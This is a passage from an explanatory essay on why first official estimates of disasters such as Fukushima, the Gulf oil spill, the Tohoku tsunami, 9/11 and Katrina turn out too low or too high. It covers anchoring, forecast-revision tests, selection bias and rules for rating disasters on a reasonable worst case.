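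These results make conservatism a poor general explanation for low first ratings, because the first signs of a disaster are often weak, which should lead people to overreact. Conservatism better explains why a rating hardly moves later, after strong evidence has arrived.

### Forecasters who revise too slowly

Economic forecasters provide a large field test because they publish repeated estimates of the same number and eventually learn the answer. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a sample that included 153 recession years. The table shows private forecasters' average predictions.

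| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 0.4 |

A column on VoxEU reports that forecasters responded to news in recession years, changing their average forecast every month, but not by enough. They also underestimated booms, so simple optimism doesn't explain the pattern. In December of boom years, their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low.

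However, a fair test has to include years without recessions, because looking only at recession years makes forecasters seem worse than they were. Only 12 percent of the years in the sample were recessions, so predicting growth was usually right. Even ideal forecasters would, on average, lower their forecasts for years that turned out badly.

### Whether the next revision was predictable

Officials who raise an estimate in several small steps may be anchored to the first figure, or they may be responding properly to evidence that arrives slowly. The sequence of figures looks the same in both cases, but if the officials are anchored, someone with the evidence available at each step could have predicted the direction of the next one.

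Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, state the principle in mathematical terms: ideal forecasts of a future event are *martingales*. This means that

average next estimate, given today's evidence = today's estimate

Suppose engineers estimate a leak at 10 litres a minute and expect a measurement tomorrow. If the measurement is equally likely to be 4 or 16, the average is 10 and today's estimate is sound. If there is a three-in-four chance of 16 and a one-in-four chance of 4, the average is 13, and they should raise their estimate to 13 today because they already have the evidence for it.

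The economist William Nordhaus applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by further revisions in the same direction (Nordhaus 1987, *Forecasting Efficiency*). Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments and found a pattern that would be expected if forecasters disliked large, sudden changes, which can look inconsistent. That dislike would reflect a concern about reputation rather than an error of reasoning, similar to the IAEA's worry that frequent rating changes look like a loss of control.

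Some of this evidence comes from averages across many forecasters. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, such averages can fail some efficiency tests even when each forecaster makes good use of partial information. But Fuhrer, in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, found very gradual revision in individual answers to three surveys. Although slow revision is common, other studies find overreaction. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that forecasters of company sales underreacted when their revisions were moderate and overreacted when they were large.

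Revisions can also be predictable without a psychological cause. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared betting prices with the NBM, a computer-generated forecast that the US weather service updates hourly. The forecast moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards the forecast, so its revisions were partly predictable. The forecast was missing information that traders had, and because a computer generates it, fear of looking inconsistent can't explain the pattern.

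For a disaster, the test works only if the successive figures are best estimates of the same quantity. A lower bound can only go up, and so can a count of infections in a growing epidemic. A provisional INES rating covers only what has already happened, so it may tend to rise even if assessors apply the scale correctly. The rise in Fukushima's rating from level 4 to level 7 is therefore weak evidence of anchoring.

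The oil estimates are better suited to the test, and they fail it. Officials announced an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day that left out a known leak, and later one of 12,000 to 19,000 although some of their own scientists had given far higher maximums. Both times, anyone with the full information would have expected the next revision to be upward. The Tohoku magnitude of 7.9 also fails, though less clearly. It was near the highest value the method could produce, so a large correction was much more likely to be upward than downward. These failures show that officials did not use all the evidence, but they do not show whether officials were anchored, cautious or poorly informed.

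The size of a revision provides a weaker test. If an estimate is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability, the chance that the true value is at least 62 times the estimate cannot exceed 1 in 62. Otherwise those cases alone would push the average above the estimate. A good estimate will therefore rarely turn out to be that low, but a single famous spill could be one of the rare cases.

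### Fitting the signs to a diagnosis

People who have settled on an explanation tend to interpret new signs to fit it. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason describes David Woods's analysis of 99 simulated emergencies with experienced nuclear plant crews. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their mistaken diagnoses, which were spotted only by people new to the problem. Simulators lack the fear and confusion of a real accident, but the crews were doing the jobs they were trained for.

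Three Mile Island partly fits this pattern. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the backup valve that finally stopped the leak, and that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

Assessors can keep a wrong diagnosis even when they weigh each sign sensibly, because faulty gauges are usually more common than melting cores. To show bias, researchers need evidence that people dismissed signs that together should have changed their minds. Such evidence exists for Three Mile Island by the afternoon of the first day, but probably not for the first few minutes.

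*Normalcy bias* is the supposed tendency to assume in a disaster that life will continue as usual, and so to underestimate the danger or react slowly. The term is popular, but the evidence is mostly survivors' accounts of delay, and the delay could have other causes. People often delay because they are looking for more information or for their families, or because most alarms they have heard before were false.

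In the best-known related experiment, from 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested the influence of other people by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke within six minutes, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Some who did not report it said they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour. The high reporting rate among students who were alone is evidence against a strong built-in tendency to assume normality.

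Normalcy bias is also a poor explanation for official underestimates because it doesn't predict how low an estimate will be or when it will rise. In the Tohoku tsunami, the 3-metre forecast alone may explain why some people who heard it trusted a seawall.

### Warnings that nobody puts together

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he argued that large accidents have an "incubation period" in which warnings build up unrecognised. The warnings conflict with what the organisation believes about its hazards, are scattered among different groups, or come from outsiders whom officials don't take seriously.

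The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had an incubation period of this kind. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency water because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that the same event at full power could uncover the core. The company did not pass the warning on to the plants before the accident.

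In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained how people who see a warning repeatedly can stop treating it as one, which she called the *normalisation of deviance*. On the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Engineers analysed the damage and judged that enough safety margin remained, so the flights continued. Each safe return made further damage seem acceptable. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

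Vaughan's account rests on extensive documents and interviews, and it challenged the view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. But it concerns one organisation, and both Vaughan and Turner started from disasters that had already happened. Organisations that never have an accident presumably ignore warnings too. Without studying them, researchers can't say how much ignoring warnings raises the risk of an accident.

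Both theories mainly explain why organisations fail to foresee disasters. They also apply to first ratings because habits formed before an accident affect which readings look alarming during it. At Three Mile Island, the drain pipe's high temperature should have revealed the open valve, but the pipe had run hot for so long that the supervisor discounted the reading.

Information also remains scattered once a disaster begins. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that managers and officials were unclear about the accident's gravity for four days. During the Gulf oil spill, BP had the video of the leak, government responders had worst-case figures, and the scientists best able to measure the flow had neither. Divided responsibility produces low estimates when alarming information is less likely to get through than reassuring information. Otherwise, the missing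 information could just as well be reassuring, and estimates could be too high.

### Bad news on its way up

Some evidence suggests that alarming information gets softened or lost as it passes up an organisation. In experiments published in 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people were less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even to strangers. Employees have more to lose when they tell a superior. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lower ones. The softening of bad news could explain this gap, but managers may instead have heard the engineers' figures and disbelieved them.

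People can unintentionally drop the caveats from an estimate when they pass it on. The government scientist in the Gulf had warned that the flow might be twice the estimate, but officials announced that it could be "as much as 5,000 barrels", which made a mid-range estimate sound like a maximum.

Organisations may also choose a low figure deliberately. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cited a BP document, obtained by congressional investigators, that gave an expected range of 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day. The company's public figure of 5,000 was the bottom of that range. BP faced fines for each barrel and a falling share price. Liability can also lower estimates less visibly, as it did when doctors in Puerto Rico hesitated to attribute deaths to the hurricane.

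Officials also hold back figures because they fear panic. TEPCO admitted that it had worried about how seriously the public would take news of a meltdown. Enrico Quarantelli and other disaster sociologists have found that mass panic is rare and that people more often help one another, so fear of panic is usually a poor reason to understate a disaster.

Private records can help distinguish errors of judgment from deliberate understatement. If assessors are anchored or slow to update, their internal figures should be about as low as their public ones. At Three Mile Island, managers doubted the evidence of severe damage even in private. BP's and TEPCO's internal figures were much worse than their public statements, so cognitive bias cannot be the main explanation for those statements.

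### The objection from hindsight

After a disaster, investigators know which signs mattered and can link a hot pipe, an ignored memo and a damaged seal into a story in which the outcome seems obvious. People at the time saw the same signs among many others that came to nothing. Every explanation in this section that starts from a known disaster, especially the theories of Turner and Vaughan, is therefore open to the objection that it makes the warning signs look clearer than they were.

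The objection is much weaker against the laboratory results, because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance, and against Nordhaus's test, because it uses forecasts recorded before the outcome. It is also weaker where someone reached the higher judgment at the time. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote his warning before the Three Mile Island accident, SkyTruth published its oil estimate in the first week of the leak, and the Matsushiro observatory calculated a magnitude of 9.0 ten minutes after the Tohoku earthquake began.

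One correct warning does not prove that officials should have believed it, because a group that always predicts the worst will sometimes be right. The Matsushiro method was prone to large errors. To judge whether officials were wrong to dismiss a source, investigators also need to know how often it had raised false alarms.

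## Is early underestimation systematic?

The first figures for Fukushima, the Gulf oil spill and the Tohoku earthquake were too low. This does not establish that officials generally underestimate disasters at first, because it is doubtful that these cases are typical or that a low first figure for a severe disaster is a sign of bias.

### Which cases people remember

Lists of famous revisions mostly contain figures that rose. If officials estimate a leak at 1,000 barrels a day and the true rate turns out to be 20, no one opens an inquiry and the press probably doesn't report the correction.

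Suppose engineers make 1,000 first estimates. Of these, 800 are about right, 100 are too low by a factor of ten and 100 are too high by the same factor, so the engineers underestimate as often as they overestimate. If 60 of the low estimates become scandals and only 5 of the high ones attract attention, a researcher who collects well-known revisions will find that 92 percent of them went up.

A fair test requires every first estimate, or a sample chosen without regard to how the events turned out. Even a complete list of severe disasters would be a biased sample, because severity is itself an outcome.

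### Why the worst events look underestimated

Suppose that severity across all events has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale where each whole step is a tenfold difference in size. Officials get one reading of each event, which equals the true severity plus random noise with the same mean and standard deviation.

Officials should not take a reading of 3 at face value. Moderate events are much more common than extreme ones, so a very high reading usually comes from a smaller event and some upward noise. The best estimate shrinks the reading by the share of its variation that comes from real differences between events:

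best estimate = reading × 1² ÷ (1² + 1²) = reading ÷ 2

An event of true severity 3 produces a reading of 3 on average, and therefore an average estimate of only 1.5.

| True severity | Average estimate | True size ÷ estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 32 |

These officials are unbiased. Among events they estimate at 1.5, the true severity averages 1.5, and half are milder than that. Yet among events of true severity 3, the typical estimate is too low by a factor of 32, and only about 1 event in 740 gets an estimate of 3 or more. The officials overestimate very mild events just as badly, but few people check those estimates.

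*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) derives the general result that if a share σ² of the variation in outcomes is unpredictable, ideal forecasts for events with outcome y average (1 − σ²) × y. When σ² is one half, they average half of y.

The remedy is to group events by the estimate and then average the outcomes, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends for supermarket sales. Grouping by outcome makes even perfect forecasts look wrong. For example, the forecast was too high for every item that nobody bought on a given day, because expected sales can't be negative.

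Judging forecasters only after disasters rewards alarmism. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with an alarmist who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the alarmist's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. But among roughly the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the alarmist's average error was smaller, 1.16 against 1.35.

Forecasters can face heavy penalties for missing a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

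### What the argument excuses

The statistical argument can excuse a low estimate by someone who used the available evidence well, and it shows that a large revision factor for a single extreme event is poor evidence of bias. But it is a much weaker defence of the first figures in the Gulf and at Tohoku.

In the model, noise is equally likely to raise or lower a reading. This assumption does not hold for the first Tohoku magnitude or the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, which were both too low for known reasons.

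The argument also weakens as measurements improve. If the noise in the model falls to a third, the best estimate is nine-tenths of the reading, and an event of severity 3 gets an average estimate of 2.7. The typical error is a factor of 2 instead of 32. Officials can't blame noise for a month of low estimates if they could have obtained a better measurement, as they could in the Gulf.

How far to shrink a reading depends on which events it is compared with. Tichy notes that ten sales in a day would be extraordinary for a small luxury car dealer but bad for a supermarket's orange juice. Similarly, a blowout that has destroyed a drilling rig should be compared with other blowouts. An official who compares it with all oil leaks, most of them small, will lower the estimate too much.

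Even a good estimate needs a range. When officials in the model estimate a severity of 1.5, the event still has a 1-in-20 chance of being at least 15 times larger than they think. Converted to barrels or deaths, their estimate is also the median of the possible sizes. The average is nearly four times higher because the largest possible sizes raise it so much, and officials planning for expected harm would need that average.

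### First figures that were too high

The list of dead and missing from the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 peaked at 6,886 two weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 Deleted From 9/11 Death Toll* (2003). By October 2003, the city had cut it to 2,752.

CBS News' *New WTC Death Toll Is 2,752* (2003) describes how thousands of names reached the list through telephone hotlines. Callers could add a name in minutes, often misspelled and with few details. Some people appeared twice, and some foreigners whose governments had reported them missing turned up elsewhere. Police also made about 40 arrests over false claims of lost relatives. The city took two years to remove the last 40 doubtful names.

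The count of confirmed deaths at the World Trade Center, by contrast, was too low. On 1 October 2001 it stood at 314, while police listed another 5,219 people as missing, according to RTÉ's *WTC death toll reduced by 400*. The confirmed count was about a ninth of the final toll, and the two figures together were double it.

News organisations' own totals were much more accurate. O'Clery's *NY toll may be less than 3,000* reported that when the police figure was 4,764, the New York Times could account for 2,943 dead or missing, USA Today for 2,680 and the Associated Press for 2,625. All three were within 7 percent of the 2003 total.

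High first numbers can also be hard to correct. Lipton (2001) reported in *A New Count of the Dead, But Little Sense of Relief* that US officials kept citing 5,000 or 6,000 dead for weeks after lower figures were public. The sociologist Joel Best told the newspaper that people develop an emotional stake in such a number. A first figure's influence on later judgments can therefore delay corrections, whether upward or downward.

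Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005. A week later the mayor, Ray Nagin, suggested a toll of 10,000 was plausible. Officials ordered 25,000 body bags, according to KSL (2005). Louisiana had officially listed only 71 deaths when the Irish Times published *Enormous discrepancies in disaster death toll estimates*. Nearly 40,000 people were unaccounted for, and a computer estimate of about 20,000 dead relied on that number. Most of the missing had probably survived or left the city without saying where they were going.

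The National Hurricane Center now puts Katrina's toll at 1,392 across all the affected states, about a seventh of Nagin's figure. It also lowered its estimate of the hurricane's winds when it reached Louisiana from 120 knots to 110, which changed its rating from Category 4 to Category 3. Forecasters normally estimate surface winds as 90 percent of those measured by aircraft, but the right proportion that morning was closer to 80 percent.

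At Three Mile Island in 1979, managers underestimated the damage to the core, while the NRC overestimated the danger from a bubble of hydrogen that had collected in the reactor. The NRC's chairman asked an official, Roger Mattson, how quickly oxygen was forming there. With enough oxygen, the bubble could explode and rupture the reactor vessel, which might let the core fall into the containment building.

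Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, but when there is plenty of hydrogen under pressure, the oxygen recombines with it and can't build up. Mattson's team had used the wrong formula, according to PBS, and Victor Stello of the NRC found the error on Sunday, 1 April, after a weekend of public alarm. The President's Commission called the explosion risk "a groundless fear" in a passage reproduced in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Commission added that the public never took in the correction, partly because the NRC made no effort to announce its mistake. Many people may therefore remember this overestimate as a narrow escape.

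The 2009 influenza pandemic also produced errors in both directions. *Pandemic Potential of a Strain of Influenza A (H1N1)* (Fraser, Donnelly and colleagues, 2009) estimated from early Mexican data that the virus killed about 0.4 percent of the people it infected. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) later estimated a risk of about 0.05 percent for Americans with symptoms. The gap partly reflects differences between the two countries, but missed mild cases probably also made the virus look too deadly at first, as they did with COVID-19 in Europe.

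The laboratory-confirmed count of deaths from the 2009 H1N1 influenza virus, about 18,500 worldwide, was far too low. Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012) estimated about 284,000 deaths, or 15 times as many, in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation*.

The best-known overestimate of an epidemic concerns Ebola in West Africa. In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. By the end of the epidemic, the two countries had reported about 25,000.

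The 1.4 million figure was a projection of what would happen without more intervention or changes in people's behaviour, and both then occurred. The same paper, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, also modelled a scenario in which about 70 percent of patients received care in places that limited transmission, and there the epidemic had almost ended by January. The figure is an overestimate only if treated as a forecast, so it is weak evidence of whether the CDC misjudged the epidemic's size at the time.

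### Evidence from less selective records

Earthquakes are the best events for testing whether there is a general tendency, because agencies assess many of them and most do little harm. The US Geological Survey's PAGER system estimates deaths and economic losses from the strength of shaking, the number of people exposed and the vulnerability of local buildings. It issues a green, yellow, orange or red alert, usually within about half an hour. For deaths, yellow begins at 1, orange at 100 and red at 1,000.

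*Impact-Based Earthquake Alerts with the U.S. Geological Survey's PAGER System* (Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2012) checked 16 earthquakes with alerts of yellow or above from the system's first ten months.

| Alert | Correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Final | 9 | 6 | 1 |

The first alerts show no tendency to be too high or too low, and no alert was wrong by more than one level. However, 16 earthquakes are too few to rule out a modest tendency. Choosing them by alert level may also have left out damaging earthquakes that the system rated green throughout, and those ratings would all be underestimates.

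The agency's release process can make first figures look low even when the model's errors balance. Green and yellow alerts go out automatically, while a seismologist can hold orange and red ones for up to about 20 minutes, so the review can stop a false high alert but not a false low one. Wald and colleagues prefer initial errors on the low side because these delay most recipients by only a few minutes, whereas a false red alert could set off an unnecessary response. That preference makes sense for an aid agency, but not for people with ten minutes to escape a tsunami.

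PAGER had issued 10,513 alerts by the end of 2025, 10,063 of which were green in their final version. Jaiswal (2026), in *PAGER 2.0*, reports 95 percent accuracy, mainly in separating earthquakes with little or no impact from serious ones. A system that always showed green would have matched about 96 percent of the final alerts, so the reported accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Jaiswal also notes that economic loss estimates appear too low, although there are few reliable figures to compare them with. For earthquakes with many deaths, Corrette, Marano and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts*, found that estimates were within a factor of ten.

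*Limiting the effects of earthquakes on gravitational-wave interferometers* (2016) compares first and final magnitudes and finds that agencies typically underestimate strong earthquakes at first, with less bias for small ones. Saturation is one likely reason. But sorting earthquakes by their final magnitude would produce some of this pattern even if the first estimates were unbiased, as in the model above.

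Counts of earthquake deaths start low much more consistently. Li, Wu and Zhao (2011), in *Estimating the number of casualties in earthquakes from early field reports*, examined 12 earthquakes and found that reported deaths roughly followed a curve:

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − e^(−αt))

Here N(t) is the number of deaths reported after t days, N₀ is the final toll, and α depends on how fast rescuers find the dead. If α is 0.5 per day, the count reaches 39 percent of the final toll after one day, 63 percent after two and 92 percent after five. Larger earthquakes generally had a lower α, so their early counts tended to be a smaller share of the final toll.

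This regularity lets forecasters correct a count before it is complete. After two days, the researchers could estimate the final toll to the right order of magnitude. Engler, Jaiswal and colleagues (2021), in *Near real-time updating of pager loss estimates*, also combined early death reports with PAGER's model. In their tests, the method reached the correct alert level within about a day even when the first alert was two levels off.

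Models that don't depend on finding bodies can be more accurate than early counts. An earthquake in Kashmir killed 86,000 people in October 2005, and the BBC was still reporting half that number after 12 days, according to InfrastructureNews. Seven months before the earthquake, the article's author had published an estimate that a hypothetical earthquake in the region would kill 67,000 to 137,000 people.

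*The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) uses experts' judgments to estimate the true tolls behind the figures in a large conflict database. Relative under-reporting was greatest for small reported tolls and disappeared at around 23,000 reported deaths. This is a rare comparison that groups events by the reported figure instead of the outcome, which avoids the selection problem. It is therefore useful evidence that such counts tend to be low, although it relies on experts' beliefs and not on later recounts.

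### Which figures err low and which err high

These results suggest that the direction of error depends more on the kind of figure than on whether it is the first one. Confirmed counts and saturated readings are likely to be too low, while missing-person lists, rumours and projections that assume no response are likely to be too high. The table compares early figures with later ones.

| Early figure | Kind | Early ÷ later |
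|---|---|---|
| Tohoku, energy implied by the first magnitude | Saturated reading | 0.02 |
| 2009 influenza, deaths | Confirmed count | 0.07 |
| World Trade Center, 314 dead | Confirmed count | 0.11 |
| World Trade Center, 6,886 dead and missing | Mostly missing persons | 2.5 |
| Katrina, 10,000 dead | Official's guess | 7 |
| Ebola, 550,000 reported cases | Projection without further response | 22 |

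The US Geological Survey describes a similar pattern for earthquakes in *A General Note about Earthquake Casualty Totals*. It says that over its more than 40 years of issuing alerts, first body counts were usually very low and the next estimates were often much too high. This supports the rule with evidence from outside the table, but it is a general observation without published figures.

Part of the rule is true almost by definition. A count of confirmed deaths is a lower bound unless someone has made a mistake, so it must rise if more bodies are found. The rule also doesn't cover every early estimate. BP's undocumented estimate of 1,000 barrels a day was far too low, though it was neither a confirmed count nor a reading from a saturated instrument.

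Official counts can also be too high. The National Hurricane Center originally reported more than 1,800 deaths from Hurricane Katrina, then lowered the total to 1,392 after researchers studied victims' medical records. It raised the toll for Hurricane Maria the same day, according to FOX Weather's *Hurricane Katrina death toll drops, Hurricane Maria fatalities rise*.

Haiti's earthquake of January 2010 is the hardest case for the rule that early estimates are too low. The day after it struck, President René Préval suggested 30,000 to 50,000 deaths, and a senator soon suggested 500,000. The first official estimate, based on buried bodies, was 65,000 to 75,000. The government's figure rose to 212,069 by 6 February and 316,000 by the first anniversary.

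Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel (2013), in *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll*, compared these figures with a survey of damaged buildings and estimated about 137,000 deaths (range 122,000 to 167,000). If they are right, the first official estimate was about half the true toll and the last was more than double it, so the revision factor of about 4.5 greatly exaggerates the original error. Their result depends on how they weighted several uncertain methods, but the official increase is hard to believe because the last 93,000 deaths would have required officials to identify about 327 more victims every day for over nine months.

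Daniell and colleagues also observe that many initial earthquake tolls need multiplying by about 3. That multiplier would correct Préval's guess quite well but make the senator's figure absurdly high. Their historical examples include early underestimates by governments that wanted to limit panic or blame, and overestimates by governments that were overwhelmed or wanted aid.

Whether a count is too low or too high often depends on whether it is easier to add a case or to remove one. Missing evidence keeps a confirmed death count low, because an examiner needs evidence to add a name. It keeps a missing-person count high, because removing a name also requires evidence. Neither requirement applied in Haiti, where later totals rose without published evidence for the added deaths.

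## Confirmed evidence or reasonable worst case as the basis for rating

Officials who wait for proof before raising a rating tend to rate disasters too low, for the same reason that counts of confirmed deaths start low. They could instead start with a high rating and lower it only when they have proof. This would prevent many underestimates, but false alarms also do harm. After the Fukushima accident, hurried evacuations killed frail people who would almost certainly have survived the radiation.

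### Two rules and three uses

Under a confirmed-evidence rule, an event receives the highest level that it has almost certainly reached, because the established facts already meet that level's criteria. Under a worst-case rule, it receives the level of the *reasonable worst case*, a severe outcome that the evidence leaves plausible. This is the highest level for which the probability that the event has reached it, or will reach it, exceeds some small threshold, such as 5 percent.

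Suppose the firefighters at the leaking tank are sure that the leak is above 100 litres an hour and think there is a 1-in-10 chance that it is above 1,000. They would rate it level 2 under the confirmed-evidence rule and level 3 under the worst-case rule.

The better rule depends on what the rating is for. Regulators who compare accidents need a record of what happened, and ratings based on worst cases that never came about would make it unreliable. The confirmed-evidence rule, which INES follows, suits them. Commanders deciding what to mobilise need to know how bad things could get, because an evacuation takes hours and may come too late if they wait for proof. Members of the public deciding whether to leave need to know both what has happened and what officials fear, and a single level cannot express both.

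### When to act on the higher level

Let p be the probability that an event belongs at the higher level. If officials act on that level and the event turns out milder, they waste C, the cost of a false alarm. If they don't act and the event is severe, they lose L, which is the harm that acting would have prevented, minus what acting would have cost. On average:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

cost of not acting = p × L

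Acting is therefore the better choice when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

| L ÷ C | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

If a missed level 3 leak would do 20 times as much harm as a needless stay-indoors message, the threshold for sending the message is a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. The firefighters should therefore send it at a probability of 10 percent, even though they think the leak is probably at level 2. Officials who follow this rule will raise many false alarms. When the probability is just above 5 percent, sending the message is still the right decision, even though about 19 alarms in 20 will be false.

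The formula assumes that officials must act now or never. Suppose instead that they could learn whether the event is severe by waiting a day, and that the delay would add a loss of only L/10 if it is. They should act at once only if p exceeds C ÷ (C + L/10), which is 1 in 3 when L is 20 times C. Waiting makes sense when delay does little harm, as with a slow leak, but not when a tsunami is approaching.

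Officials need to consider the worst that could happen, estimate how likely it is, and know the harm that rating a disaster too high or too low would cause. Governments had trouble with all three at Fukushima.

### Warnings that don't wait for confirmation

Since March 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency has based its first tsunami warning on a worst case whenever it suspects that its initial magnitude estimate is too low, as it was in 2011. The agency assumes the largest earthquake expected in that area, or a preset maximum magnitude. It describes the expected waves as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving heights in metres, and adds a headline comparing them with the 2011 tsunami. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, it replaces the words with heights based on a moment magnitude and sea-level readings. It installed 80 seismometers that can record strong shaking without going off the scale,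 so that it would have the moment magnitude in time.

The agency chose to err on the high side at first because a power cut might stop a second warning from reaching people. It also now groups forecast heights into five classes and announces the top of the class, so a forecast of 3.5 metres is announced as 5 metres. The 3-metre forecast for the 2025 Kamchatka earthquake therefore covered any height above 1 metre and up to 3 metres.

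During a major warning, the agency no longer publishes wave heights of a metre or less, because such figures may have misled people in 2011. It says only that it is observing the waves.

A worst-case rule suits tsunamis because most people lose an hour or two if they climb a hill needlessly, while people who stay may drown. The assumed maximum still depends on what seismologists consider possible, and the 2011 earthquake was much larger than researchers had expected in that area.

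US nuclear plant operators declare one of four emergency classes, from "unusual event" to "general emergency", based on plant conditions such as lost power or falling water levels. They can declare the highest class when core damage is imminent, before anyone has measured a radioactive release, and must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

Japan had a comparable trigger in 2011. TEPCO reported that it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors, and the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency about four hours after the earthquake. The government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave that evening, a day before NISA issued its level 4 INES rating. This first evacuation did not depend on the INES rating, so the low rating did not delay it.

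Public health has the simplest trigger. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to report even a single case of four diseases to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (2008) requires them to report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread internationally, or it might lead to travel or trade restrictions.

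Countries have since made the rules more explicit about early signs. Amendments in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) list clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must assess with these questions. They also define a "pandemic emergency" to include diseases at high risk of spreading widely, as well as those that already have.

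These rules still require confirmation of an early sign, such as a laboratory finding that one patient has smallpox, but they do not require proof that an epidemic has begun. Even a small probability of an epidemic justifies a report to the WHO, because the report does not by itself close a border or a school. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the list of diseases as a model for reporting AI incidents before harm occurs.

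### A worst case that was not the worst

British governments plan for emergencies with reasonable worst-case scenarios, which are meant to describe the worst plausible form of an event, excluding highly unlikely variations. After the Fukushima accident, the prime minister asked Sir John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser, what Britons in Japan should do. Beddington later recalled having "almost no information at that time", according to BCCJ Acumen's *BCCJ Event June 2011* (2011).

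On 15 March Beddington's team told Britons in Tokyo that the reasonable worst case was the total meltdown of one reactor followed by an explosion. The exclusion zone would not need to exceed 30 kilometres, according to Atkinson's (2011) notes of the call in *Japan Nuclear Update*. Beddington briefed the Cabinet on a worst case the same day. Within 24 hours the situation was worse than his most pessimistic forecast, and this delayed the advice to leave Tokyo, according to Wright (2011) in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*.

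The scenario had focused on the reactors, but Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing* records that by 18 March Beddington was also worried about the pools of used fuel. By then Britain had begun advising its citizens to consider leaving Tokyo. Domain-b's *UK was set for 'worst case scenario' at Fukushima* (2011) reports that government documents from the height of the crisis describe a reasonable worst case with a larger release than Chernobyl's. The government used this scenario to plan for handing out iodine pills and screening airline passengers. Yet in public, the UK Government's *Japanese earthquake update* had called it "wholly wrong" to compare the accident with Chernobyl.

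The used fuel did not burn, so the larger scenario did not happen. But the pools holding it were a known hazard at a damaged plant, and the first scenario should have included them. A worst case covers only the dangers that planners think of, and people who hear that 30 kilometres is "the maximum" may take it as a guarantee.

### The 50-mile advice

On 13 March 2011 the NRC urged Americans in Japan to follow the Japanese government's advice, which it thought consistent with US practice, according to Beyond Nuclear's *NRC's initial assurances at beginning of Fukushima Daiichi nuclear emergency prove false* (2012). Japan was then evacuating people within 20 kilometres (12 miles) of the plant. Three days later the NRC (2011) advised Americans within 80 kilometres (50 miles) to leave.

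The agency had little reliable information about the reactors. In a June letter to Senator Jim Webb, the NRC (2011) explained that its staff had modelled releases on "hypothetical, but not unreasonable" assumptions. In one calculation, reactor 2's containment failed completely and radioactive material escaped unfiltered for ten hours. A person 50 miles away would have received 81 millisieverts, eight times the US guideline for protective action.

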